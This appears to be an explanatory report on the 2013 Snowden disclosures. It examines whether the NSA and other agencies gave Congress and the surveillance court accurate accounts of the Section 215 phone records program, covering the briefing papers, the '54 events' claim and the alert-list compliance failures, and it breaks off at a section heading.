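# The 2013 Snowden Disclosures and Whether Intelligence Agencies Tell Their Overseers the Truth

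## How US intelligence agencies are overseen and what Snowden disclosed

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing articles based on classified documents taken by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA collects foreign communications for the United States, and the documents described programs that also took in Americans' messages or calling records. Until then officials had explained these programs to some members of Congress and to a secret court, and had spoken about them to everyone else in general terms or not at all. After the leaks, outsiders could compare the explanations with the programs, and some of the explanations did not match. People who have studied the mismatches still disagree about whether the agencies deceived their overseers or mostly made mistakes about complicated systems and then reported the mistakes themselves.

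The disagreement is about agencies' candor with their overseers, the outside bodies whose job is to check them. Candor here means giving an overseer information that is true, complete and timely enough for it to do its job, and correcting errors promptly. Outsiders can rarely check a secret agency's candor against documents, so the 2013 record also bears on the newer question of whether agencies that control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, would tell legislators and courts the truth about what their systems do.

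### The agencies and the committees in Congress

The NSA, part of the Defense Department, ran the programs at issue. The government requested Americans' phone records in the name of the FBI, which investigates terrorism inside the country. The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sits above both agencies as coordinator. Congress created the post in 2004, and James Clapper held it from 2010 to 2017. Justice Department lawyers represent the agencies in court.

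Congress took little interest in checking intelligence work before the Senate and the House set up their intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). The law requires the President to keep the two committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, but they have few ways of finding out whether the President has done so. Halchin and Kaiser (2012) name secrecy as the main reason in *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. While a committee on farm policy can hear from farmers, economists and reporters who know as much as the department does, an intelligence committee hears chiefly from the agencies, which also decide what to classify.

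Members of Congress also have few staff with security clearances. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member may have no more than two cleared personal staff, and neither may hold the clearance for Sensitive Compartmented Information, the category that protects intelligence sources and methods. Senators may have two cleared personal staff, or three if they sit on certain committees. A House member who does not sit on the intelligence committee may ask to see its files, but the committee can refuse, offer only a briefing, or forbid the member to bring staff or take notes. The executive branch can ask for even tighter limits. For some covert operations, it may tell only the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees) instead of the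 full committees.

Members of Congress who do learn classified information cannot easily use it. Everyone in the House swears an oath not to disclose it. Senators take no such oath, but the Senate's ethics committee investigates leaks from the intelligence committee. So a member who hears an official mislead the public may know the statement is false but be unable to explain why. The 9/11 Commission, which Congress and the President set up to investigate the 2001 attacks, called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" in 2004. A follow-up group under its former chairs repeated the judgment in 2011.

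### The surveillance court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC, or the surveillance court) reviews the government's applications for surveillance inside the United States. Congress created it in 1978, after years in which presidents had ordered national security wiretaps on their own authority. The fullest account of how it worked at the time of the leaks is the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, described below). The Chief Justice picks eleven sitting federal judges, who serve seven-year terms alongside their ordinary work and take turns on duty in Washington for a week at a time. Lawyers at the agency seeking surveillance draft an application, and the Justice Department revises it, sometimes after sharp exchanges with the agency. The court's small legal staff then look for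 weaknesses and write an analysis for the duty judge, who may ask for more information, impose conditions, hold a hearing or signal a refusal.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court does scrutinize the government's applications. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that 24.4 percent of the matters submitted between July and September 2013 underwent substantive changes. But the court's staff can test an application's reasoning only against the facts the government supplies, because they have no separate access to the facts. In 2013, nobody had the job of arguing against the government before the court.

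Ordinary courts also hear only from the government when police want a search warrant, but the person searched usually finds out afterwards and, if prosecuted, can challenge what the police told the judge. Targets of the surveillance court's orders almost never get that chance. As of January 2014, apparently no defendant had ever obtained the statement of facts behind such an order. So an error in a secret application will usually come to light only if the government reports it.

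This mattered less while the court dealt with one suspect at a time. In 2004 the government began asking it to approve bulk collection programs, which gather records on everyone in a category without first naming a suspect. A judge considering such a request needs an accurate account of how a large technical system works, and only the agency that runs the system can give one. Former judges of the court told PCLOB that they had been comfortable hearing only government lawyers on individual requests, but would have made better decisions about new programs if someone had argued against the government.

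In August 2013, the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, wrote in a statement to the *Washington Post* that the court "is forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it receives. He added that it lacked the capacity to investigate breaches of its orders and was in the same position in that respect as any other court. The ABA Journal's *Surveillance court chief says it must rely on government* quotes the statement. The *Post*'s story, reposted by the open-government coalition NFOIC, noted that the court therefore could not, short of drastic steps, check the government's assurance that the breaches it reported were unintentional.

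### Inspectors general and the privacy board

Inspectors general investigate the agencies they work in, so they can see files that a judge or senator may never think to request. Their weakness at the time was a lack of independence. Halchin and Kaiser note that under a 2010 law, the head of the NSA appointed the agency's inspector general and could remove that person. The same law created an inspector general for all the intelligence agencies. The President appoints this inspector general with the Senate's consent, and only the President can remove them.

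The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is a five-member executive-branch board with access to classified information. No more than three members may belong to the same party. The board had no members from January 2008 to August 2012, while the phone records program was running. Its chairman took office on May 29, 2013, one week before the first Snowden story. The board began its first full study of a government program after the leaks. For that study, it read classified court opinions and inspector general reports and watched a demonstration at the NSA. It reported that the agencies cooperated fully.

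The board has since lost most of its members again. President Trump's removals in January 2025 left it with one member, and it needs three for a quorum, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). The same Judge Reggie Walton ruled two of the removals unlawful that May. He warned that an unlimited power of removal would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee", as quoted in The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*. The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended his ruling in July during the appeal. In 2026 the board's staff still publish reports, but PCLOB's *Events and Press* page lists only one member, Beth Williams.

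### Metadata and content, Section 215 and Section 702

Telephone metadata are records of which number called which, when and for how long. Content is what the callers said. Records of calls to a clinic or a lawyer can reveal a good deal about the caller, even without their content.

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act covers business records. From 2006 to 2015 the government used it, with the surveillance court's approval, to collect metadata on most Americans' phone calls in bulk.

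Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, let the government collect the content of foreigners' communications from US companies without a warrant for each target, provided the foreigners were abroad. Americans' messages and calls to those foreigners could be collected too. The court reviewed the government's general procedures once a year instead of approving individual targets. These included minimization procedures, the rules limiting how agencies search, keep and share information about Americans. Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, but orders already issued stay in force. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, and that Congress was debating a renewal in November.

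Confusing the two laws has also led to confusion about whether officials have been candid. A statement that the NSA does not target Americans may be accurate for Section 702 but still mislead a listener about Section 215, under which the agency held records on nearly everybody.

### June 2013 and the declassifications

On June 5, 2013, the *Guardian* published a surveillance court order to the phone company Verizon. The Washington Times (2013) reported the same day that the FBI had obtained the order on April 25 and that it ran until July 19. Verizon had to give the NSA, on an "ongoing, daily basis", records of all calls in its systems, including calls wholly within the United States. On June 6, the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* published stories that drew on leaked NSA slides about PRISM, the collection of targets' communications from internet companies under Section 702.

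The government confirmed both programs within days. On June 12 thirteen senators from both parties asked PCLOB for an unclassified report, so that the public and Congress could have what they called "a long overdue debate". Federal prosecutors' criminal complaint against Snowden is dated June 14. During the same month President Obama told Clapper to declassify as much as he could about the programs, and releases followed through the rest of the year:

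- July 31: the court's main order for the phone records program, dated April 25, 2013, and earlier reports to Congress about bulk collection, listed in FAS's *July 2013 Intelligence News* (2013).
- August 21: surveillance court opinions on Section 702, including one from October 2011 that found part of the NSA's collection unlawful.
- September 10: a set of phone records documents, which Clapper (2013), in *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence Community Documents Regarding Collection Under Section 501*, announced.
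- September 17: an opinion of August 29 giving the court's legal reasons for allowing the phone records program. It was the first such opinion, seven years after the court had first approved the program. The ACLU's *FISC Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) page lists it under freedom-of-information litigation, so the government may not have released everything of its own accord.

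By November, nearly 2,000 pages had been declassified, according to the National Archives' *DNI General Clapper Declassifies Additional IC Documents About Collection* (2013). They included 20 orders and opinions of the FISA court and 24 documents that the agencies had given to Congress, according to the DNI's statement, reproduced in NNSquad's *DNI Clapper declassifies dozens of new NSA/FISA docs*.

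These papers matter more to the question of candor than the files Snowden took. A leaked slide can show what a program did, but it seldom records what an official told a judge about it. A court opinion on a breach of the rules often does, because the judge has to describe what the government said earlier to explain what was wrong with it. Much of the evidence against the agencies therefore comes from opinions released after the leaks, and many of those opinions exist because the government had reported a problem to the court. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence conceded "unintended misrepresentations" to the court in its cover letter to the August release (ODNI 2013), and presented the documents as proof that the agencies find, correct and report their errors. That is a fair point, but it comes from the party under examination, and the public could read none of these opinions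 until after an illegal leak.

The record is also lopsided because, as PCLOB observed in January 2014, the official releases dealt almost exclusively with programs that had already leaked. Outsiders can't tell whether officials were more or less candid about the rest. Clapper told the Senate that month that the lesson for him was to "lean in the direction of transparency", but he also insisted that the leaks had done "profound damage" to intelligence collection (Aftergood, 2014, *DNI Clapper*).

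### Five failures of candor

The documents show at least five different failures that need different remedies, so "lying to Congress" is too blunt a description.

1. A false statement is an untrue statement by an official who knew the facts. The definition leaves open what the official had in mind at that moment, which is often the very thing in dispute.
2. An inaccurate description given in good faith comes from someone who believes it. The official who signs a court filing may never have worked on the system in it, and the engineers who built the system may never see the filing. PCLOB, after reading the classified files, saw no evidence of bad faith by anyone involved in the phone records program.
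3. An omission leaves out a fact the overseer needed, although every sentence spoken or written may be true.
4. A late correction arrives after the overseer has already acted on the error, by renewing an order, say, or voting on a law.
5. Access can be so restricted that a disclosure informs nobody. An agency may put an accurate document in a locked room, and the people entitled to read it may have no staff to help them, no notes to take away and no reason to suspect that it is important.

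One episode can involve several of these. An honest mistake becomes something worse if officials discover it and delay reporting it. Intent is the hardest part to establish, because documents show what an official said and sometimes what the official had been told, but seldom what the official believed. A wrong description harms an overseer whatever the intent, because a judge who relies on it approves something other than the real program.

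### Who was told

An agency can be candid with one audience while misleading another on the same subject at the same time. According to ODNI, the intelligence and judiciary committees received the court's 2011 opinions and the papers behind them in October and December 2011 and September 2012. The public got them in August 2013. The best-known example is Clapper's denial at an open Senate hearing in March 2013 that the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice argued in an interview for *James Clapper's testimony one year later* (Contorno, 2014) that he misled the American public but could not have misled the committee's members, who knew about the program.

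It matters who is told the truth because each audience can act on it differently. The surveillance court can refuse an order or attach conditions to it. A committee can question officials in secret, draft legislation or press for changes to a program, but it cannot change the law by itself. That takes a vote of the whole Congress, and most members do not sit on the intelligence committees. Congress twice extended Section 215 while the phone records program was running, and the program's defenders argued that Congress had accepted the court's reading of the law by doing so. PCLOB rejected the argument, partly because accepting it would leave the public unable to know what the law is or to hold representatives to account for their votes.

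Secrecy from the public has a stronger justification than secrecy from the other audiences, because foreign targets can learn anything the public learns. That does not justify untrue public statements, since officials can decline to answer. But a refusal can itself reveal information, so an official who wants to protect a program may find an outright denial safer.

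## Bulk phone records and what Congress was told about them

The NSA collected phone records in bulk for more than four years before the surveillance court approved it. In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the agency to intercept certain international calls and emails without warrants and to gather telephone and internet metadata in bulk. He renewed the authorization every month or two. According to PCLOB's January 2014 report, officials told key members of Congress and the court's presiding judge that the program existed, but at first they did not ask the court to rule on any of it.

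That changed after the *New York Times* revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005. The *Times* did not mention the phone records, but *USA Today* reporters were looking into them by early 2006, and the companies that had been handing them over grew worried. So the government looked for a law under which the court could compel the companies to cooperate, and chose Section 215. Its legal memorandum is dated May 23, 2006. Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order the next day, with no opinion explaining why the law allowed the program, and collection continued without a break.

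### How the program worked

About every ninety days, the FBI applied to the court on the NSA's behalf. Once a judge agreed, the court secretly ordered each phone company to send its new calling records to the NSA every day until the order expired. NSA technicians put the records into a common format and could remove unwanted data, such as numbers with very high call volumes. The NSA stored the rest for up to five years.

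Analysts could search the database only by starting from a "seed", usually a phone number, that met a standard called reasonable articulable suspicion (RAS). One of 22 designated NSA officials had to find specific facts suggesting that the number was associated with a terrorist organization named in the court's order. No judge reviewed the individual numbers. In PCLOB's example, a search would be justified if one intelligence report showed that a person had emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity and another report gave that person's phone number. If a number seemed to belong to an American, officials could not rely solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as attending a rally or a particular place of worship, but they could weigh it along with other evidence.

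The search then moved outward from the seed in "hops". The first hop took in every number that had been in contact with the seed, the next took in every number in contact with those, and the court allowed one more after that. If every number has 75 contacts that the search has not already reached, the total grows like this:

- First hop: 75 numbers
- Second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- Third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

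PCLOB made the same assumption and got 5,625 and "over 420,000", so its illustration is correct. An analyst could see the complete calling records of the seed and of every number in the first two hops. The 421,875 numbers in the third hop appeared only as parties to calls with second-hop numbers. A real search on someone with 75 contacts would probably reach fewer people, because people who call each other tend to have contacts in common. But the third hop accounts for almost all the growth, and the government had specially requested it. The NSA's internet metadata program, which the court approved in 2004, stopped at two hops. Government lawyers wrote that a third hop was useful for phones because phones, unlike email accounts, do not receive spam.

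The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. At 421,875 numbers each, 300 searches would reach about 127 million numbers if none overlapped, in line with PCLOB's estimate of more than 120 million. Late that year the court allowed the NSA to run the searches automatically and put the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search that store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose without meeting the RAS standard again, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to record those searches. A legislator who heard only the accurate figure of fewer than 300 seeds would have had little idea how many people's records analysts could search.

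### The secret meaning of "relevant"

The 1998 law that became Section 215 let the FBI ask for records from only four kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental firms, and only if it had specific reason to believe that the person concerned was a foreign power's agent. The 2001 Patriot Act removed both limits. Many people thought the new power was too broad, and after a long public debate Congress added a requirement in March 2006 that the records be "relevant to an authorized investigation". Two months later, government lawyers told the court that all the phone records they wanted, which covered most calls in the country, met this requirement.

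The lawyers argued that because terrorists use telephones, records of their calls must be somewhere among billions of others. Nobody can tell in advance which records those are. The NSA can find them by tracing contacts from a known suspect, but only if it already has the records to trace. They concluded that all the records were relevant because the method depends on having all of them.

PCLOB called this reasoning circular. It makes any records relevant as soon as the government builds a tool that needs them, so the word "relevant" no longer limits what the government can collect. The board noted that terrorists also send emails, open bank accounts, book hotel rooms and borrow library books, and the same argument would cover everyone's records of these things.

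After the leaks, the government also defended the program by comparing it to ordinary litigation, where courts often let one side demand a large body of documents to find the few that matter. PCLOB accepted the comparison but thought it counted against the program. Investigators can demand a broad range of a doctor's records, most of which will prove innocent, but only if they already suspect that doctor of health care fraud. In its applications for phone records, the government named several terrorist organizations and declared the records relevant to the investigations of all of them, and no fact about any one investigation limited what the NSA could collect.

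Officials could honestly believe the government's reading of the law, since many lawyers accepted it. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re production of tangible things from [redacted information]* notes that many different judges of the surveillance court approved the program over the years. A federal district judge in New York endorsed the reasoning in December 2013, and two of PCLOB's five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, did not join the finding that the program was unlawful.

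The government still kept its reading of Section 215 secret, which is a problem of candor even if the reading was right. People who read a public statute reasonably assume they know roughly what it allows. If the government has adopted a meaning they could not guess from the text, they are mistaken about the law even though nobody has told them anything false. In 2005 and early 2006, members of Congress publicly debated how to tighten Section 215 while executive branch lawyers were working out how to base the phone records program on it, and the plan never came up in the public debate.

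Official descriptions made the misunderstanding worse. The Press Herald reported in July 2013 that officials had compared Section 215 to the power to obtain records in a grand jury investigation, and that some lawmakers later said they took this to mean case-by-case collection. The comparison was badly misleading about what the NSA was doing, although it had some basis in the statute, which since 2006 had limited Section 215 to items that could be obtained with a grand jury subpoena or another court order.

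PCLOB argued that the government could have stated openly that it meant to use Section 215 for continuing bulk collection, while keeping the operational details secret. Defenders of the secrecy usually say that publishing the interpretation would have given away the program, and terrorists might have stopped using phones. Openness would have had some disadvantages, but officials still defended the program as a vital tool after it became public in June 2013, so they evidently did not think that public knowledge of its outline made it worthless.

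The surveillance court also received an incomplete legal account, at a time when it heard from nobody else. According to PCLOB, the 2006 memorandum left out several difficulties:

- Whether Section 215 allowed the court to order companies to hand over records that did not yet exist, day by day.
- That the statute describes records going to the FBI, while these would go to the NSA.
- Whether the internet program, which the lawyers cited as a precedent, was really comparable. It had covered only selected channels likely to carry terrorist messages.
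- The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which forbids phone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances. A Section 215 order is not on the list.

The government itself raised the privacy act in late 2008, after the court had renewed the program about ten times. Judge Reggie Walton considered the conflict and decided that Congress had implicitly allowed the orders. Judge Howard might well have reached the same result in 2006 if he had known about the conflict. These omissions concern law more than fact, and a judge can look up a statute. But the court had no opposing lawyer, who would have pointed out the conflict early.

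### The 2009 and 2011 briefing papers

The intelligence and judiciary committees knew much more than the public because they had received the original application and order and officials had briefed them. Other members of Congress knew less, but they would have to vote when Section 215 came up for renewal. In September 2009 Silvestre Reyes, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, asked for a document he could show them. On December 14 the Department of Justice (2009) sent him a five-page classified paper and a letter in which it agreed that "all Members of Congress" should have access to information about the program.

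The letter allowed members to read the paper only in the committee's secure offices, for a limited period, with committee staff watching. They could not copy it or take their notes out of the room. Executive branch officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions. Cleared staff of the committees and the leadership could also see it, but members' personal staff could not.

A member who read the paper in the room would have learned the most important fact, that the court's orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls made entirely within the United States. Such a plain statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that the executive branch set out to hide bulk collection from Congress as a whole.

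The paper contained no legal analysis, so a reader could not learn how "relevant" had come to cover everybody's phone records. It explained the RAS standard and stressed that nobody looked at most of the records, but PCLOB pointed out that it did not mention the hops, which extended a query from a number to its contacts and then to their contacts. A member of Congress would have read about "limited queries" without learning that a single query could return the records of thousands of people.

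The paper's account of the NSA's mistakes was also mild. It described "technical compliance problems and human implementation errors", said there had been no intentional or bad-faith violations, and said that tools had worked in a way "not completely consistent" with the court's orders. Nine months earlier, Judge Walton had written that the agency's systems "were never adequately designed to comply" with the rules, after learning that the NSA had been checking incoming records against thousands of numbers that did not meet the RAS standard. The intelligence committees had heard about this in detail, but other members reading the paper would have had no reason to suspect anything so serious.

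To justify the program, the paper cited the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers. The NSA had intercepted his calls to an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen without realizing that he was making them from San Diego. The department said the phone records program closed the gap that had let him plot undetected. PCLOB disagreed. The NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked US phone companies for records of calls to that one number. The CIA also knew who Mihdhar was and that he had a US visa, but failed to tell the FBI.

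The paper seems to have reached members late. The two intelligence committees made it available before Congress extended Section 215 in February 2010, according to the Obama administration's later white paper on the program. But the committee leaders' letters to colleagues, which the white paper cites, are dated February 23 and 24, and the extension became law on February 27. If most members got their first notice from those letters, they had at most a few days to learn about a program that the executive branch had described to the committees ten weeks earlier.

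The Department of Justice (2011) sent an updated version to both committees on February 2, 2011, with similar conditions and the same request to show it to all members. The update mentioned that the court had restricted part of the program until the NSA's compliance improved. Its concluding paragraph changed the description of the phone and internet programs from "vital" to "important", but still said they could produce intelligence "not otherwise available to NSA". The NSA later ended the internet program after deciding it had limited value.

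Senators received notice of the updated 2011 paper within a week, but House members apparently did not. The administration's white paper, quoted in emptywheel's *Administration's Own White Paper Backs Claim Mike Rogers Did Not Share Dragnet* (2013), states that both committees shared the 2009 paper but mentions only the Senate committee sharing the 2011 one. Wallsten (2013) noted the same omission in the *Washington Post*. Representative Justin Amash's office had also found it in a letter from Clapper and asked the House committee about it. His office told International Business Times, for *NSA FISA Metadata Program*, that the committee confirmed it had chosen not to make the document available.

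The committee, by then under Mike Rogers, disputed that it had left members uninformed. Its spokesperson called informing them before votes "a top priority", in a statement quoted by Techdirt (2013), and the committee had invited all members to classified briefings. A briefing helps less than a document here, because a member who has never heard of a program has little reason to attend and does not know what to ask. Members first elected in November 2010 were worst off because they had missed the earlier paper. By emptywheel's count, 65 of them voted to extend Section 215 in 2011, enough that they could have changed the result by voting against it.

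The House committee withheld the paper from other members even though the executive branch had asked for it to be shared, so the executive branch was not to blame for that failure. But officials who said in 2013 that Congress had been informed relied on accounts that left this out, and a congressional office and a few attentive readers had to discover the omission.

### The senators' warnings

Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew about the program and thought the public should know about it too. On May 26, 2011, the day Congress extended Section 215 for four years, Wyden warned on the Senate floor that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Udall gave a similar warning. In March 2012, they told Attorney General Eric Holder in a letter that there was a significant gap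 between what most people thought the law allowed and what the government secretly claimed it allowed.

The warnings were accurate but achieved very little before the leaks. Neither senator could tell the public which records were at issue or how many, so listeners could not judge whether the senators were exaggerating. Because he could not disclose these details himself, Wyden tried to get an answer from Clapper at an open hearing in March 2013.

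According to the Press Herald, Wyden and Udall also complained that even in top-secret briefings to their committee, officials had "significantly exaggerated" the effectiveness of the program that collected email records. This is a more serious charge than secrecy from the public, because agencies are supposed to be able to speak freely to the intelligence committees, whose members had to decide whether the programs were worth keeping.

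### Whether Congress approved the program

When the program became public, the Obama administration argued that Congress had known about it and voted to keep it. The evidence for this was stronger than critics sometimes acknowledge. By law, the Attorney General must send the four intelligence and judiciary committees the court's significant opinions and a summary of its important legal interpretations. Officials testified about the program at a closed House hearing on October 21, 2009, and the ACLU's *NSA Joint Statement Before the House* (2013) reproduces their statement. The Justice Department twice offered a paper for every member to read, but some members did not take up the offer. Senator Jim Inhofe said in June 2013 that he had learned about the program from the news (HuffPost 2013), although the Senate committee had twice made a paper on it available to him.

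Other members of Congress had found it difficult to learn about the program. Senator Jeff Merkley told reporters he had needed "special permission" to do so. Even some members of the intelligence and judiciary committees felt limited in their ability to challenge the program, according to the Daily Herald's *Lawmakers say obstacles limit oversight of NSA surveillance*.

The administration's argument from the two renewals relied on a presumption courts sometimes make, that when Congress reenacts a statute, it accepts how courts or agencies have interpreted it. PCLOB replied that the presumption cannot override clear statutory language, and that Congress had no judicial interpretation to accept because the surveillance court had not yet written an opinion explaining its approval. Most members could not read the orders or applications, or consult their own staff or an outside lawyer about them.

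Ordinary courts had no occasion to examine whether the program was legal until the leak. The American Civil Liberties Union sued on June 11, 2013, six days after the *Guardian* published the Verizon order, and lost in the district court. In May 2015, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled that the program had never been lawful under Section 215. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection*, the court held that the government had failed to show that the bulk records were relevant to an authorized investigation.

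Judge Gerard Lynch's opinion also rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the legal interpretation behind the program by renewing the law, because many members and the public did not know about that interpretation. The judges did not decide whether the program violated the Constitution, and they did not order the NSA to stop immediately, since Congress was about to vote on the program.

The court was surely right that two or four committees knowing about the program is different from Congress knowing about it. It is harder to say whether fuller disclosure would have changed the votes. The closest test came in July 2013, seven weeks after the first story, when Amash proposed to cut off money for bulk collection. The House rejected his amendment by 217 votes to 205, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Fractured Consensus Seen in House Vote on Surveillance*. A narrow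 majority therefore still supported the program after it became public, but the members who voted had also heard striking claims about what it had achieved.

### The 54 events

In June 2013 intelligence officials compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism "events" to which the newly revealed programs had contributed. The figure soon became the standard public answer to whether the programs worked. But the list included any case to which either Section 215 or Section 702 had contributed, and the phone records collected under Section 215 had played a part in only 12. The other 42 could not be used to judge the value of collecting Americans' calling records.

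Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Judiciary Committee, had read the classified list. At a hearing on July 31, a week after the House vote, he said the list did not show that the phone records had helped stop dozens or even several terrorist plots. John Inglis, the NSA's deputy director, told him that 13 of the 54 events had a connection to the United States and that the phone records had contributed in 12 of those. Inglis could name one case that came close to depending on them. In October the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, agreed with Leahy that the 54 events were not all plots. The Washington Times (2013) reported that members of both parties complained at the July hearing about inaccurate official claims, though these concerned the scope of the surveillance more than its results.

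PCLOB, which had access to classified files, then examined what the phone records had added in each of the 12 cases. It sorted the results into seven kinds of success, and some cases fell under more than one.

| What the phone records did | Cases out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Suggested that a foreign suspect or plot had no US connection | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about a known suspect or plot | 7 |
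| Helped set priorities in an urgent investigation | 4 |
| Arguably helped identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped disrupt a plot | 0 |

The most famous case was the 2009 plan to bomb the New York subway. The NSA found it by monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Najibullah Zazi, a man in Colorado, had written to the courier for advice about mixing explosives. The FBI followed Zazi to New York, and he gave up the plan after an imam told him that agents had been asking about him. The phone records produced one concrete result, a previously unknown number belonging to a conspirator, Adis Medunjanin. The FBI already knew about Medunjanin and did not arrest him until months later, so getting the number quickly made no visible difference.

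The phone records repeated what the FBI had learned by other means about an early plot against the New York Stock Exchange and about David Headley, who helped organize the 2008 Mumbai attacks. Three more cases were similar. In the remaining five, the absence of calls suggested that a foreign threat did not extend to the United States. PCLOB acknowledged that this can save investigators time but doubted that it justified collecting everyone's records.

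A fair defense of the program has to rest on arguments other than the list. PCLOB acknowledged that intelligence is cumulative and that one source seldom stops an attack alone. Because the NSA already held five years of records, it could search them quickly and see at once that two suspects had a contact in common. Cook wrote in her separate statement that the majority measured the program's value too narrowly. Some officials compared the program to fire insurance, which is worth having even if the house never burns. PCLOB replied that the program had given no advance warning of the subway plot, the attempted airliner bombing at Christmas 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

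This is a reasonable debate, but the figure of 54 did not inform it. Officials could defend their wording because they had claimed only that the programs "contributed" to the events. A legislator deciding about phone records would naturally have understood the claim differently. The correction came only after a senator with access to the classified list compared it with the public claims.

Officials could describe the program as close to decisive in only one case, that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego resident who sent money to the Somali terrorist group al-Shabaab. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI that a San Diego number had been in indirect contact with a number it was tracking in Somalia. The FBI traced the San Diego number to Moalin, whom it had investigated and dropped some years earlier, and reopened the case. A jury convicted him and three others in 2013. Sean Joyce, the FBI's deputy director,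 presented the case to Congress that June as a success for the phone records program. PCLOB thought it was perhaps the program's strongest case, but noted that the number had already come up in other FBI investigations. The board was not convinced that finding the link required bulk collection, since the NSA was already tracking the Somali number. It accepted, however, that conventional techniques might have taken longer or been less likely to find the link.

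Moalin appealed, and in *United States v. Moalin* (2020) the Ninth Circuit held that the collection had violated the surveillance statute. The blog Electrospaces explains that the government's applications had listed many terrorist organizations without tying them to a single investigation. The judges still upheld the convictions because they concluded, after reading the classified record, that the phone records had not tainted the evidence used at trial. They added that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record.

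The remark is brief and the record behind it is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how Joyce's account differed from the file. The remark also helped the government, which by 2020 had an interest in showing that the phone records had mattered little to the prosecution, though in 2013 officials had wanted to show the opposite. Joyce may have believed what he told Congress. But seven years after legislators heard that the program had solved the case, three judges with access to the file warned against taking such statements at face value.

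### The 2015 law

Section 215 was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and this time everyone in Congress knew what it had been used for. In early 2014, President Obama had already limited searches to two hops and asked the surveillance court to approve each seed except in emergencies. If each number had 75 contacts, the two-hop limit alone cut the reach of a search from 427,575 numbers to 5,700.

Congress let the provision lapse briefly, then passed the USA Freedom Act on June 2. The act prohibited bulk collection under Section 215 and made changes to the court and to public reporting. Phone companies would keep their own records, and the government could ask the court for records within two hops of a specific number that met the RAS standard. The NSA's bulk collection ended that November, after a six-month transition.

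When the ACLU's case returned to the Second Circuit that autumn, Judge Lynch wrote that Congress had "endorsed our understanding" of the word "relevance" (quoted in emptywheel, 2015). He inferred Congress's view from what it had enacted, much as the government had done with the votes of 2010 and 2011. But in 2015 members had been able to read the interpretation before they voted.

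## Inaccurate reports to the surveillance court about phone record searches, 2006 to 2009

The surveillance court knew far more about the phone records program than most members of Congress did. Each time the NSA asked to renew the program, it had to report on how it was following the court's rules. For almost two and a half years, those reports inaccurately described one of the main ways the NSA used the records. Judge Reggie Walton explained what had gone wrong in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), issued on March 2.

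The court allowed searches only with numbers that met the RAS standard. Walton wrote that almost all the records concerned people the FBI was not investigating, which would ordinarily have been enough to refuse the application. The court had approved it partly because of the limits on searching, so a false account of the searches undermined the approval.

### How the alert list worked

The alert list contained phone numbers that interested the NSA's counterterrorism analysts. Every day, the NSA's computers compared incoming records from the phone companies with the list. The system produced an alert if a foreign number on the list had been in contact with any American number, or if an American number on the list had been in contact with any foreign one. The NSA had used such a list before the court approved the program, to help analysts decide what to look at first. Two days after the court's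 first order in May 2006, the agency gave instructions to rebuild it.

The new list had two parts. An alert on an RAS-approved number could set off an automatic search of the stored records. An alert on an unapproved number went to a supervisor, and no one could use that number to search the stored records unless the supervisor decided it met the standard. NSA staff therefore thought of the daily comparison as a way of finding numbers worth checking.

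Each comparison was still a search, because it could reveal that a number had been in touch with someone in the United States. On January 15, 2009, the list held 17,835 numbers, of which 1,935, or about 11 percent, had RAS approval. The NSA was checking the other 15,900 against Americans' calling records every day, and the government conceded that the court's orders did not allow this.

The practical effects were more limited than those figures suggest. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, stated in a sworn declaration attached to the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) that the NSA had sent out 275 reports based on the phone records since May 2006, and that 31 of them had begun with automatic alerts. The NSA found no report that used an unapproved number as the seed for a search of the stored records. In one case, a supervisor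 approved a number after an alert on it, and the search that followed gave the FBI 11 new numbers.

The alerts stayed inside the NSA. At first they did not show the American number to the analyst, but in January 2008 the agency began including it so that analysts could set priorities more easily.

### How the false description reached the court

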